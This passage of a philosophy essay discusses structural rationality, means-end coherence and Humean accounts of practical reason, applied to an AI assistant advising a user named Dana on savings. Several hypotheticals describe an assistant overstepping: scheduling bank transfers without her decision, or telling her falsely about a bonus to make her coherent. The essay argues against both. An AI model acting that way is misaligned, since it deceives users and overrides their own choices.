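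Demircioglu tries to combine both sides by arguing that moving from incoherence to coherence is always progress, but that some ways of doing it are better. Similarly, a football team improves its reputation by winning, and improves it more by winning spectacularly. On this view, Freddie makes progress when he changes his mind about the dancing, though he could have done better. Demircioglu treats the difference between better and worse repairs as part of structural rationality, whereas Way explains it with separate rules. Both can criticise Dana for rationalizing without denying that her attitudes now fit together.

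### When the end and the belief cannot change

The wide form avoids bootstrapping by leaving people a choice of repairs. Kieran Setiya, drawing on work by Patricia Greenspan, argues that it stops working when the choice disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument using a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival:

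1. The ruler ought to give up the intention to stay in power, give up the belief, or intend to kill his rival.
2. He is psychologically unable to give up either the intention or the belief.
3. So intending to kill his rival is a necessary means to doing what he ought to do.
4. If someone ought to do something, they ought to take the necessary means to it.
5. So the ruler ought to intend to kill his rival.

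The fourth step is a transmission principle, which carries an "ought" from an end to the necessary means. Joseph Raz reaches a similar conclusion from the broader principle that a reason to do something is also a reason to do anything that would bring it about, even if it isn't necessary. Intending the murder would make the ruler coherent, so on Raz's principle any reason to be coherent gives him a reason to intend it, even if he could become coherent by changing his mind instead.

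Raz's principle has an implication that seems wrong: hunger gives a person a reason to die, since dying would end the hunger, as eating a sandwich would. Raz accepts such results and holds that the reason is heavily outweighed. But a narrow-scoper could answer the bootstrapping objection the same way, and the wide-scope form would then lose its main advantage.

The principle about necessary means is harder to give up, though Broome rejects it. Bratman suggests instead that people have reason to be coherent because they have reason to govern themselves, and that a ruler who can't revise his ends isn't governing himself in this matter. The ruler then has no reason to be coherent, so no such reason can transmit to the murder. Brunero objects that the ruler might not know his ends are fixed. If he deliberates carefully and decides on the murder, he does seem to govern himself. Bratman also has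 to concede that the ruler remains irrational even though he has no reason to be coherent.

### An assistant that holds the goal fixed

A real inability to change one's mind may be rare, but software can easily produce the same effect. Suppose the assistant's developers store Dana's savings plan and the $1,000 figure in its memory and design it to pursue stored goals. When Dana asks for a trip every month, the assistant can't alter the plan or the figure. The only repair left is for Dana to make the deposits, so the assistant will recommend them, advise against the trips or, if it has access to her bank account, schedule the transfers. Its developers may believe that Dana is free to resolve the conflict however she likes, but the assistant will still act as if the requirement were narrow-scope.

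Setiya's argument doesn't justify this behaviour. Making the deposits is the only way to make the stored data consistent, but Dana could also become coherent by changing her mind. In one respect the assistant is even stricter than a narrow-scoper. If Dana drops the plan and the assistant's memory isn't updated, it will keep urging deposits after the narrow requirement has lapsed.

A repair can also fail if it holds the belief fixed. If Dana starts in March with nothing saved, ten deposits of $1,000 will bring her to $10,000 by the end of December, so she now needs to save $1,200 a month. An assistant that treated $1,000 a month as settled would get her to make every deposit and still leave her $2,000 short.

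This mistake is easy to make because sentences like "If you intend to save $12,000, and that takes $1,000 a month, you should make the deposits" sound true. Fogal argues in *Rational Requirements and the Primacy of Pressure* (2020) that they usually are true, as claims about the best response if the intention and the belief don't change. An assistant can therefore tell Dana that she should make the deposits if she is keeping the plan, but it would be wrong to leave out that condition.

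### One moment or several

The requirements discussed so far concern attitudes held at one time. Schroeder and Kolodny prefer requirements that connect attitudes held at different times, because only these seem able to guide what a person does next. Kolodny argues that the requirements govern processes, such as forming or dropping an attitude. This is plausible for some requirements, such as the one against wishful thinking, where the wish and the belief may each be unobjectionable and the fault lies in how the wish led to the belief.

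A wide-scope requirement that spans several months, however, can lose its symmetry. Such a requirement might forbid Dana to have the savings plan and the belief in January without intending to make the deposits in March. By March she can no longer change what she thought in January, so she can comply only by intending to make the deposits, even if she sensibly dropped the plan in February. Similarly, someone who has already drunk can obey a law against driving after drinking only by not driving.

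If the ban applies only when she still has the plan and the belief in March, then January no longer matters, and the requirement again concerns a single time. Kiesewetter and Worsnip say it remains controversial whether any version of the requirement can connect different times and still leave the choice open.

The most promising suggestion for an assistant is Way's, that if someone is akratic now, rationality requires them to go on either to form the intention or to drop the belief. Both repairs remain available because they come after the present conflict. In Dana's case, the assistant should check what she intends and believes today and let her decide how to continue.

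### Pressure in place of requirements

Fogal argues that both sides are wrong to look for strict requirements, because each candidate has exceptions. Suppose Dana intends to save $12,000 and believes that the deposits are necessary, but also believes that they would leave her unable to feed her children. She is incoherent, but the problem hardly seems to be that she doesn't intend to make the deposits, as a strict means-end requirement would imply.

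The requirement against akrasia has exceptions too. Fogal uses Brunero's example of Jack, who believes he ought to punish his daughter. Jack knows he can't shake this belief, though he also believes he lacks good evidence for it. If he decides not to punish her, he is akratic, yet his decision seems more sensible than his belief. Setiya's argument suggests that the wide-scope requirement would instead favor intending the punishment, because Jack can't drop the belief and so has no other way to comply.

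Fogal proposes replacing requirements with pressure that attitudes exert on one another. Pressure has a direction, for or against an attitude, and a strength. If Dana intends an end and believes that a means is necessary, there is substantial pressure on her to intend the means. Rationality requires her to intend it only if nothing defeats that pressure. Her belief that the children would go hungry exerts opposing pressure. A suspicion that she made an error in her spreadsheet would weaken the original pressure by undermining her belief that the deposits are necessary.

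Fogal suggests estimating the strength of the pressure by imagining that the attitudes were fully justified and asking how much they would then support the further attitude. If Dana is certain about the $1,000 figure, the pressure is strong. If she thinks there is a fair chance of a bonus that would make the deposits unnecessary, the pressure is weaker. Fogal doesn't offer a scale, so an assistant couldn't calculate the strength.

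Fogal also holds that only attitudes exert pressure, which explains much of what narrow-scopers noticed. If Dana hasn't thought about the deposits, her plan and her belief that they are necessary press her towards making them, and she has no attitude that presses her to drop the plan. If she has decided against making them, that decision is also an attitude, and together with her belief it presses her to give up the plan.

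Fogal illustrates the second kind of case with Tom, who believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself can't. Any two of these beliefs put pressure on him to give up the third. If he is equally confident of all three, the pressure doesn't determine which he should give up, and rationality requires only that he not keep them all. Fogal's model therefore gives something like the narrow-scope result when Dana has overlooked the deposits and something like the wide-scope result when she has rejected them. Her belief about the $1,000 is a partial exception, since her intentions to save and not to make deposits aren't evidence about what saving requires.

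Defenders of strict requirements can reply that Dana violates the means-end requirement in Fogal's cases and also has a further problem. Fogal thinks this counts one conflict more than once, but concedes that his examples don't settle the matter. Defenders could add that the requirement holds only when other things are equal. Fogal responds that whatever makes other things equal would then provide most of the explanation. His model has a practical advantage for an assistant, because it makes the assistant consider the rest of what Dana thinks before it treats the missing deposits as the mistake.

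Fogal and Risberg add that attitudes can avoid conflict without supporting each other. If Dana decides to make the deposits, her plan and her belief support that new intention. If she drops the plan instead, her remaining attitudes don't conflict, but they may be unrelated. The wide-scope requirement doesn't distinguish between these results. But the extra support doesn't show that she should keep the plan, since a poisoner's attitudes can support each other just as well.

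The table applies these views to Dana's three repairs. Demircioglu develops his account mainly for akrasia, and the table extends it to means and ends.

| View | Start the deposits | Drop the plan | Revise the belief that they are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide scope alone | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Wide scope with basing rules | Permits | Permits for a good reason, such as a friend's illness; forbids for a bad one | Permits on evidence, such as a confirmed bonus; forbids as wishful thinking |
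| Narrow scope | Requires while she has both the plan and the belief | Does not forbid; the requirement lapses | Does not forbid; the requirement lapses |
| Demircioglu's hybrid | Permits and probably prefers | Permits as progress | Permits as progress |
| Fogal's pressure, if she has overlooked the deposits | Prefers, and requires if nothing defeats the pressure | Permits; the pressure ends | Permits; the pressure ends |
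| Fogal's pressure, if she has decided against the deposits | Permits | Permits | Permits, but with little pressure towards it |
| An assistant that holds the plan and the belief fixed | Treats as the only repair | Rules out | Rules out |

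## Whether incoherence alone gives an assistant a reason to correct it

Once the assistant has confirmed that Dana's attitudes about saving conflict, the fault on the structural account is their combination, not any single attitude. The account gives even less reason to object to the trips, which aren't part of the combination.

It also isn't obvious why the combination matters. If Dana ends the year with $3,000 saved and happy memories of Lisbon, she may not feel she lost anything by having attitudes that didn't fit together.

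### Kolodny's challenge

Niko Kolodny raised this problem in his 2005 paper "Why Be Rational?". Kiesewetter and Worsnip point out that the question is easy to answer for substantive rationality, because nobody needs a further reason to do what they already have most reason to do. Structural requirements don't depend on the balance of reasons, so it is fair to ask what reason anyone has to follow them.

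Kolodny also argues that coherence seems to play no part in how people deliberate. When Dana wonders whether she really needs to save $1,000 a month, she looks at her payslips and bills. When she wonders whether to save at all, she thinks about emergencies and about the friends she would see less often. Once she has weighed all this, it would be strange to add "and my attitudes would fit together". If that consideration led her to believe that she needs to save $1,000 a month, she would believe it for what philosophers call a reason of the wrong kind, one unrelated to whether the belief is true, as if someone had paid her $50 to believe it.

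Some philosophers answer Kolodny by arguing that coherence serves something else people have reason to want, such as keeping their money or governing their own lives. They have to show that coherence always serves this goal and that people always have reason to pursue it. Kiesewetter and Worsnip judge that nobody has yet shown both. Worsnip also argues that the same reason needn't cover every kind of incoherence, which would make this easier to show.

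### A money pump

The argument about money applies best to preference cycles. Dana prefers a trip to a laptop, the laptop to $600 in savings, and the savings to the trip. Suppose she would pay $1 to act on any of these preferences. She starts with a booked trip, and a trader offers her three swaps.

| Trade | Dana gives up | Dana receives | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The trip | $600 in savings | $1 |
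| 2 | $600 in savings | The laptop | $2 |
| 3 | The laptop | The trip | $3 |

Dana now has the trip she started with and $3 less. After 100 rounds she would have lost $300. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. It is an appealing argument for an assistant because it doesn't depend on whether trips are better than laptops. Dana presumably prefers the trip and the $3 to the trip alone.

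We can't tell from the pump which preference is at fault, since losing any one of them would protect her. If she stopped preferring the savings to the trip, she would refuse the first trade and keep the trip. If she stopped preferring the laptop to the savings, she would pay $1 and end up with the savings. If she stopped preferring the trip to the laptop, she would pay $2 and end up with the laptop. These outcomes differ a good deal, and she can't use the argument to choose among them.

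Dana could also keep all three preferences and refuse to trade once she saw where the trades led. Kiesewetter, in *Review of Fitting Things Together*, accordingly says that money pumps give strong prudential reasons not to choose in line with cyclical preferences. He is less sure that the preferences themselves are irrational if they never lead to cyclical intentions and don't reflect judgments about which option is better.

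Kiesewetter and Worsnip add that there is no obvious way to money-pump someone who is akratic, so exploitation can't explain what all incoherence has in common. The trader would also need to know all of Dana's mental states, and will almost certainly never appear. Many philosophers conclude that a money pump only reveals an irrationality that was already there.

The trader is less far-fetched when an AI assistant makes purchases for Dana. If it stores her three preferences and automatically swaps one option for another whenever she would pay the fee, it could run the whole cycle without anyone trying to exploit her. But its developers could prevent this by making it check with her before it pays to return to something she has already given up. That would protect her money without changing her preferences.

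### Governing oneself

Michael Bratman's answer covers the savings plan as well as preference cycles. In his view, people govern themselves when their stance on a question guides their actions. While Dana's attitudes conflict, she has no clear stance on saving, so her reason to govern herself is also a reason to be coherent.

This explains why the conflict might bother Dana even if it never costs her money. But the explanation is less convincing for trivial cases. Suppose she intends to buy stamps on the way home, knows she must leave work by five to do so, and doesn't intend to leave by five. She is incoherent, but she has hardly lost control of her life. Bratman could reply that she fails to govern herself in this small matter. In that case, her reason to be coherent seems equally small, and an assistant would have little reason to interrupt her.

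If Bratman is right, it also matters how Dana becomes coherent. An assistant that moved $1,000 out of her account every month would make her bank balance match her plan, but she wouldn't have decided whether to keep the plan. To help her govern herself, it would have to give her what she needs to decide, such as an estimate of how many trips she could afford if she kept the plan.

### Ruling out combinations before weighing reasons

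Worsnip thinks coherence matters at an earlier stage, when people work out which options to consider. He proposes that if a combination is incoherent, that is a reason to treat it as "off-limits" in deliberation. So Dana should compare both saving and making the deposits with doing neither, rather than decide whether to save and then treat the deposits as a separate question. She can then weigh those options on their merits without thinking about coherence again. This would explain why coherence seems irrelevant when Kolodny looks for it among her reasons.

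Worsnip thinks that ruling out these combinations is simply the fitting way to deliberate, whether or not it brings some further benefit. Kiesewetter compares this to claiming that the rules of grammar give people a reason to speak grammatically even when it doesn't help anyone understand them. He also imagines a player who can save someone's life by making an incorrect move in a game, and argues that the correctness of another move gives the player no reason at all to make it. In his view, an activity can have standards of correctness without giving anyone a reason to meet them.

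People may also deliberate this way for a simpler reason. In a review of *Fitting Things Together*, Jonathan Way considers someone deciding whether to attend a conference in Auckland, which they can reach only by flying. They don't consider attending without flying because they can't do it. Similarly, if Dana's figures are right, she can ignore the option of saving $12,000 without the deposits because it isn't possible. Ted Poston, also reviewing the book, makes a similar point about beliefs. If Dana has evidence that three claims can't all be true, that evidence is already a reason not to believe all three.

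The simpler explanation seems better for an assistant. Suppose Dana's employer has sent an email confirming a bonus that makes the deposits unnecessary, and the assistant has seen it but Dana hasn't. Saving without the deposits doesn't fit her current beliefs, but it is a real option and the assistant should mention it.

Another response to Kolodny is to reject his question. Hussain (2007), in *The Requirements of Rationality*, compares it to asking why one should be moral. H. A. Prichard argued in 1912 that the moral question rests on a mistake, because someone who accepts that they ought to do something doesn't need another reason to do it. In Hussain's metaphor, reasons are weights on a scale, and rational requirements are the mechanism of the scale. These requirements govern how people reason but don't require them to start reasoning, just as the requirement that surgeons anaesthetise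 patients before open-heart surgery gives nobody a reason to become a surgeon.

Critics reply that the requirements of rationality aren't self-evident in the way Prichard thought moral duties were. Even if Hussain is right, his view gives an assistant little basis for intervening. If Dana isn't reasoning about her savings, rationality doesn't require her to start, much less require anyone else to make her start.

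### What an outside adviser should respond to

If there is no reason to be coherent as such, Kolodny has to explain why coherence seems to matter. His answer, which he calls the transparency account, is that people are rationally required to have an attitude when they believe they have conclusive reason to have it, so the requirement looks to them just like a reason.

Suppose Dana believes she ought to stay at home this month because she promised to look after her sister's children. When she feels that she must stay, she is responding to the promise, and coherence gives her no further reason to stay.

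An adviser may see the situation differently. If Dana's sister has cancelled and the assistant has read the message, it knows that the promise no longer gives Dana a reason to stay. It should pass on the message rather than urge her to act on an outdated belief. If her sister still needs help, the assistant might remind Dana of the promise, but its reason would be the promise and the children. The assistant doesn't need to care about her coherence for its own sake in either case.

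The account fits the savings plan less well. Dana may intend to save without believing that she has conclusive reason to, perhaps because she thinks spending the money on travel would be just as sensible. In that case, the missing deposits don't conflict with any belief about her reasons. Kolodny later avoids this problem by denying that means-end coherence is a separate requirement. He still accepts the requirement against akrasia, but he explains cases like the savings plan by the reasons for and against each attitude.

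Jason Bridges argues in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* (2009) that the transparency account fails. According to Kiesewetter and Worsnip, he and Hussain both object that rationality also seems to matter when we judge or advise other people. We can criticise someone as irrational, or recommend an option as rational, without sharing that person's beliefs about reasons. The account explains why Dana feels pressure to do what she believes she ought to do, but not why a friend who disagrees with that belief would still fault her for akrasia.

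Calling someone irrational seems more serious than saying they broke an arbitrary rule. In *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, Way contrasts morality and prudence, which have real authority over people, with etiquette and freemasonry, which don't. Irrationality seems closer to imprudence than to a breach of etiquette. Kolodny's defenders could reply that the friend is asking Dana to consider the matter from her own standpoint, from which she does see a reason. That may explain some advice, but it doesn't explain criticism of people who will never hear it.

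Even so, an outsider can fault a combination of attitudes without wanting the person to act on any of them. Suppose a caller posing as Dana's bank persuades her that she ought to move her savings to a "safe account". She feels uneasy and doesn't intend to do it, so she is akratic. An assistant that recognises the scam could end the akrasia by helping her make the transfer, but that would be terrible, and it is hard to see how her coherence would count even slightly in its favour. The assistant should tell her about the scam. That would probably make her coherent too, but the reason to tell her is to protect her money.

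Hussain's own view allows for this, since he argues that an observer can accept that someone with a false belief is required to reason in a certain way and still think the person shouldn't have that belief. So he and Bridges seem right that outsiders can judge people's rationality. But Kolodny's account still seems right about advice. The assistant should respond to the facts about the caller, not to the conflict in Dana's mind.

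Way and Worsnip also disagree about whether such a judgment can be a criticism if the person has no reason to be coherent. Worsnip thinks it can, because people criticise things as unskilful or unfunny without claiming that anyone ignored a reason. Way replies that calling a eulogy unfunny needn't be a criticism, since there may be no reason for a eulogy to be funny. He suggests that incoherence is a reason against having the whole combination. Dana would then have a reason to change something, but no reason to prefer one change over the others.

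### From a requirement on Dana to permission for the assistant

An assistant's developers might defend correcting her as follows:

1. Rationality requires Dana not to have these attitudes together.
2. So she has a reason to stop having them together.
3. So the assistant has a reason to get her to stop.
4. So the assistant may change her attitudes to make them coherent.

To derive a reason from the requirement, the developers must assume that people always have reason to be rational, which Kolodny denies. Nicholas Southwood defends the assumption by arguing that the requirements of rationality are demands that come from a person's own first-personal standpoint. Coons and Faraci object that such demands could give people genuine reasons or resemble rationality, but not both. If Southwood is right, the demands on Dana come from her own standpoint, and it isn't clear why the assistant should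 enforce them.

The developers must also assume that Dana's reason is a reason for the assistant. This is often true. If she has a reason to avoid an icy step, anyone nearby has a reason to warn her. But some reasons are for people to do something themselves. If Dana owes her sister an apology, the assistant can't make it for her by writing and sending one without her knowledge. On Bratman's view, Dana's reason to become coherent is more like her reason to apologise, because she has to do it herself.

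When rationality requires someone to be coherent, it can't always follow that others may make that person coherent. The developers would have to assume that it does to reach their conclusion. A chess player has good reason not to leave her queen undefended, but a spectator who notices the danger may not move the piece for her. In Dana's case, the easiest way to make her coherent might be to tell her, falsely, that a large bonus is coming. If she believed it, she would no longer think the deposits were necessary and her attitudes would fit together, but she would be misinformed and no closer to having $12,000.

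A narrower premise is more plausible. If Dana asked the assistant in January to warn her whenever the plan was slipping, it may warn her about the missing deposits. But then her request gives it permission, and her incoherence only shows when to warn her. Without such a request, the developers would have to answer the usual objections to paternalism, and they couldn't do that by pointing to her incoherence.

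### Neutral about ends, and about repairs

The structural account has an advantage for a product that serves people with very different values, because developers can apply it without judging anyone's ends.

Poston doubts that judgments of rationality can be this neutral. He discusses Worsnip's example of Val, who intends to get a certificate this year, believes that she must attend a training session on Monday to get it, and doesn't intend to go. Poston thinks the natural explanation is that Val values the certificate highly and isn't acting to get the outcome she values most. An observer needs to know how much she values it to reach this verdict. He also notes that some philosophers believe there are true contradictions. He suggests that someone with the right background evidence might knowingly believe a claim and its denial without being inclined to give up either.

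Poston is right that an assistant can't detect incoherence without context. But the assistant only needs to know what Dana thinks and doesn't have to judge whether her ends are good. The account is therefore neutral about her ends, which is the kind of neutrality that matters most here.

Because of this neutrality, the account can't determine how an incoherence should be resolved. As Fogal explains in *When Things Fail to Fit Together*, Worsnip leaves that choice to substantive rationality. Hussain accepts an extreme version of this result. He thinks someone with only two contradictory beliefs and no way to get more evidence could rationally just pick one to give up.

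Dana's other attitudes can make some repairs harder than others because, as Hussain notes, people usually have to satisfy several requirements at once. Suppose Dana also intends to sign a lease next January and believes she will need the $12,000 for it. If she drops the savings plan but keeps the lease, she creates a new conflict. This favours making the deposits, but she could also become coherent by giving up both the plan and the lease.

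An assistant could recommend whichever repair changes the fewest of Dana's other attitudes, which would often be convenient but would also preserve old mistakes. If Dana got the $1,000 figure by misreading her payslip, and then based her budget and the lease on it, correcting the figure would be the right repair even though it would be the most disruptive.

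## The Humean test: correct false beliefs about means and leave ends alone

The Humean account allows reason to correct mistakes such as misreading a payslip. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason can never oppose a passion, a word he uses for desires as well as emotions. He reasons that only something that represents the world can be true or false, and only something true or false can conflict with reason. On his view, a passion, unlike the belief that the bank closes at five, doesn't represent anything. He thinks he makes no more of a claim about the world by being angry than by being thirsty or over five feet tall.

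But passions usually come with beliefs, and Hume allows two cases in which people may call a passion unreasonable:

1. It rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist. For example, Dana is excited about a festival in Lisbon that the organisers have cancelled.
2. It leads someone to choose means that won't achieve the end, because they are wrong about causes and effects. For example, Dana buys lottery tickets to reach her $12,000 because she thinks she is due a win.

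Hume thinks a passion can be called unreasonable in only two cases: when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when the person is wrong about what will achieve their end. In his view, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to knowingly prefer a lesser good to a greater one. Even in the two cases he allows, the belief is strictly what is unreasonable, and the passion is called unreasonable only because it accompanies that belief.

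### Derived and ultimate preferences

To apply this test to a user, an assistant has to know why the user wants something. A preference is derived if the user wants the thing because they believe it will lead to something else they want, and ultimate if they want it for its own sake. Hume calls the willing of means "only secondary" because it disappears once we learn that the means won't work.

Many preferences are partly derived and partly ultimate. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a formula for how the parts combine. The value of an outcome *o* to a person is

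V(*o*) = r(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over every other outcome *x* that *o* affects

where r(*o*) is the value she places on *o* for its own sake. The simple version of the impact term can be rearranged as

Impact(*o*, *x*) = [V(*x*) − V(not *x*)] × [P(*x* given *o*) − P(*x* given not *o*)]

The first bracket is how much she cares about *x*, and the second is how much she thinks *o* changes the chance of *x*. A Humean assistant may correct the probabilities in the second bracket, but it has to accept r(*o*) as given.

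The test then has four steps:

1. Ask what the user wants the thing for, and repeat the question until they have no further answer.
2. Identify the beliefs that connect the preference to those further ends.
3. Check the beliefs, and tell the user about any that are false.
4. See what the user wants now, and leave it alone.

De Font-Reaulx illustrates the first step by quoting an example from Hume's later work. A man exercises to stay healthy, and he wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. If someone asks him why he hates pain, he can't give a reason, so avoiding pain is an ultimate end.

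An assistant can sometimes work out these connections without asking. De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot. Someone who knows that she doesn't want flu, and that she thinks the vaccine helps, can predict that she will want it. Someone who only sees her get the shot can infer that she wants to avoid flu. The same reasoning applies to things a person has never had the chance to choose. De Font-Reaulx doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health.

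De Font-Reaulx complains that researchers usually represent what people want with a utility function, which records how much a person values each outcome but not why. Such a function can show that Miriam values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values being vaccinated because it protects her from flu. An assistant that stores only a ranking of Dana's options therefore can't carry out the Humean test, however accurate the ranking is.

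The fourth step is a useful check on the first. Hume claims that when someone convinces him that a fruit doesn't taste good, his longing for it stops. That doesn't always happen, since plenty of people still fear spiders they know are harmless. But if Dana still wants something after learning that it won't bring about the end she mentioned, she may well have wanted it for another reason too, and the assistant should find out whether she did before telling her she is being unreasonable.

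### The forgotten bonus

Suppose Dana has forgotten that her employer will pay her a bonus of $7,200 after tax this autumn. With the bonus, she needs to save only $4,800 of her $12,000, or $400 a month for twelve months. She was unwilling to set aside $1,000 a month, but she is happy to set aside $400. When the assistant reminds her of the bonus, she drops her false belief about how much she must save each month and starts the smaller deposits, and her attitudes no longer conflict.

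She hasn't had to give up either end, the savings plan or the trips, because $400 in savings and $600 in travel add up to the $1,000 a month she thought the savings alone would take. Her reluctance to deposit $1,000 was harmless, although it had looked like the problem.

In the formula, let *o* be depositing $1,000 a month instead of $400. Suppose Dana values reaching her target at 100 points and missing it at 0, and the larger deposits would reduce her enjoyment by 12 points. While she has forgotten the bonus, she thinks she has a 95 percent chance of reaching the target with the larger deposits and a 5 percent chance with the smaller ones. The larger deposits are then worth 78 points more to her than the smaller ones (90 − 12). Once she remembers the bonus, she estimates a 90 percent chance with the smaller deposits and still 95 percent with the larger ones, which are now worth 7 points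 less (5 − 12 = −7). Her preference should reverse because her beliefs about her chances have changed, although she cares about everything as much as before.

Hume makes a similar point about a merchant who adds up his accounts with someone. The merchant wants the total so that he knows what sum will pay his debt, and the arithmetic wouldn't influence him if he didn't care about paying.

The assistant has to check its own beliefs as carefully as Dana's. The bonus has to arrive before the year ends, and she has to be willing to save all of it. If she has already missed the January and February deposits, she needs $480 a month for the remaining ten months. If she won't set aside even the smaller amount, the conflict remains on a smaller scale.

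### Gin, petrol and cigarettes

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. He wants to mix the contents with tonic and drink them.

Lord and Plunkett, in *Reasons internalism*, distinguish motivating reasons, which explain why someone did something, from normative reasons, which justify it. The man's belief would explain his drinking the petrol, but it is much less clear that anything justifies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two theories that base what people ought to do on their strongest intrinsic desires, meaning desires for things for their own sake. The subjective theory combines these desires with what the man believes about his circumstances, so he ought to drink, while the objective theory combines them with his actual circumstances, so he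 has no reason to drink.

The objective theory is the better guide for an assistant that knows what is in the bottle. The assistant can warn the man without questioning his ends, since he wants gin. The structural account can't explain why he needs the warning, because his attitudes fit together. The same is true of the coherent Dana, who saved money while owing money on a high-interest credit card. If she did this because she thought it would leave her better off, the Humean test would identify that belief as the mistake.

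De Font-Reaulx raises the harder case of a man who values smoking because he falsely believes that it has a negligible effect on his health, and who wouldn't smoke otherwise. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke. On the Humean test, his preference is a mistake by his own standards, so the AI has grounds for telling him the facts. If he then says that he enjoys smoking enough to accept the risk, the test gives no further grounds for objecting.

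The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different smoker, who intends to smoke out of habit even though his strongest intrinsic desire is for health. He doesn't seem to believe anything false. A theory based on the strongest desires can count his intention as irrational, but Hume's can't, because Hume says that knowingly preferring one's lesser good isn't contrary to reason.

### Failing to act without a false belief

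The test also misses cases where people know the means to their end but don't take them. In an example of Broome's, a man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He is clearly irrational, yet he has no false belief to correct. Christine Korsgaard points out that rage, depression or grief can also keep people from taking means they know are necessary.

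Dana might be like this. If there is no bonus, the $1,000 figure is correct, and she may know it. Hume would then have to say either that she doesn't really intend to save or that she isn't irrational. Many philosophers accept the second answer and conclude that Hume was sceptical about practical reason altogether, since he thought that only beliefs could be reasonable or unreasonable, but Kieran Setiya disputes this.

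Present-day Humeans usually add a requirement of means-end coherence to Hume's two exceptions. This lets them say that Dana has gone wrong, but they then face the structural account's difficulty in choosing between repairs. To choose one, a Humean has to look at what else Dana wants.

### When two ultimate ends clash

Suppose Dana wants financial security and time with her friends, each for its own sake. She has all the facts, and she can't afford both the deposits and the trips.

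A Humean assistant should first check whether the ends really clash. Dana wants flights only as a means, and her friends could visit her instead, or she could make longer trips less often. Apparent conflicts between ends are often conflicts between the means people have thought of so far, and the test still applies to those.

If the clash remains, the assistant could favour the stronger desire, but "stronger" can mean several things. Hume distinguishes violent passions, which people feel intensely, from calm ones, which cause little emotion and are "more known by their effects". Dana's excitement when she sees a cheap fare may be violent, and her concern for security calm. The assistant would favour the trips if it judged strength by how enthusiastically she writes, but might favour the savings if it looked at her decisions over several years.

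Hume says that what people call strength of mind is the tendency of calm passions to prevail over violent ones. He treats it as a virtue, not as obedience to reason, and he doesn't think calm passions have more authority. Which passion wins depends on a person's general character or present mood. He also warns that a trivial good can sometimes produce a stronger desire than a great one, just as a one-pound weight can lift a hundred pounds if it is well placed. So even if the assistant could measure which desire influences Dana more, that wouldn't show that this desire matters more to her.

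Some Humeans appeal instead to higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Harry Frankfurt's example is an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. Dana may similarly wish that she weren't so easily tempted by cheap fares. That wish is good evidence of what she would like an assistant to do, particularly if she has turned off fare alerts. But a higher-order desire is still a desire, and Gary Watson asked why it should have special authority. If Dana wishes she cared less about her friends only because her parents taught her that needing company is weak, her desire to see them may express her values better than her wish to care less.

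The remaining option is to say that reason has nothing more to offer. The assistant can tell Dana that if she saves $1,000 a month, each trip delays her target by about eighteen days, and then leave the choice to her. This answer fits Hume's text best. It can seem unhelpful, but it keeps the assistant from presenting its own preference for thrift as a correction. It doesn't address Broome's worry that a Humean can't apply even the rules of consistency without judging some preferences irrational in themselves.

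### What an idealised Dana would want

Many philosophers in the Humean tradition have gone further by asking what people would want if all their mistakes were corrected. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. If Dana wants to travel only because a school friend once mocked people who stay at home, her desire might fade under this treatment.

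Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good depends on what he would want himself to want if he made no errors in reasoning and were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" (quoted in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*). Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

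In this theory, the informed self advises the actual person rather than serving as a model to imitate. An informed Dana would already know the date of her bonus and have no reason to look it up, but she would still want the actual Dana to look it up.

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) went further than Hume and opened intrinsic desires to criticism. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) explains that the earlier book required a person's intrinsic desires to be suitably general and to form a coherent, unified set. If Dana cares deeply about her parents' old age but not at all about her own, then on Smith's earlier account she might have to extend the concern to herself, even if she has no false beliefs.

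Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to AI in 2004. He proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. He starts from a Humean case in which someone wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, that person wants box B.

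Reminding Dana of her bonus is like pointing to box B. Predicting what she would want after years of reflection is a much larger step. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain someone's extrapolated wishes to their present self. An assistant can tell Dana what it knows and see whether she agrees when the distance is short, but if it is long, she can't check the prediction, and the assistant's theory of her replaces her own judgment.

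### Why idealise, and which way

David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what entitles these philosophers to replace people's actual desires with improved ones. We prefer to read a thermometer in good light because we then read it more accurately, and the temperature doesn't depend on what we think it is. If informed desires are likewise better at detecting what is worth wanting, then some things are worth wanting whether or not anyone desires them, which Humeans deny. If informed desires don't detect anything, it is unclear why they should count for more than the desires people have. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a later reply to David Sobel, Enoch again observes that such theories rarely count all of our actual responses.

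The petrol case suggests a partial answer. The man's actual desire for gin is enough to explain why we should correct his belief about the bottle, since drinking petrol won't satisfy that desire. We don't have to assume that gin is worth wanting. But this reasoning supports only corrections that help people get what they already want. It doesn't explain why Dana's ultimate ends should give way to those of a calmer or more unified version of her, unless she wants to become that person.

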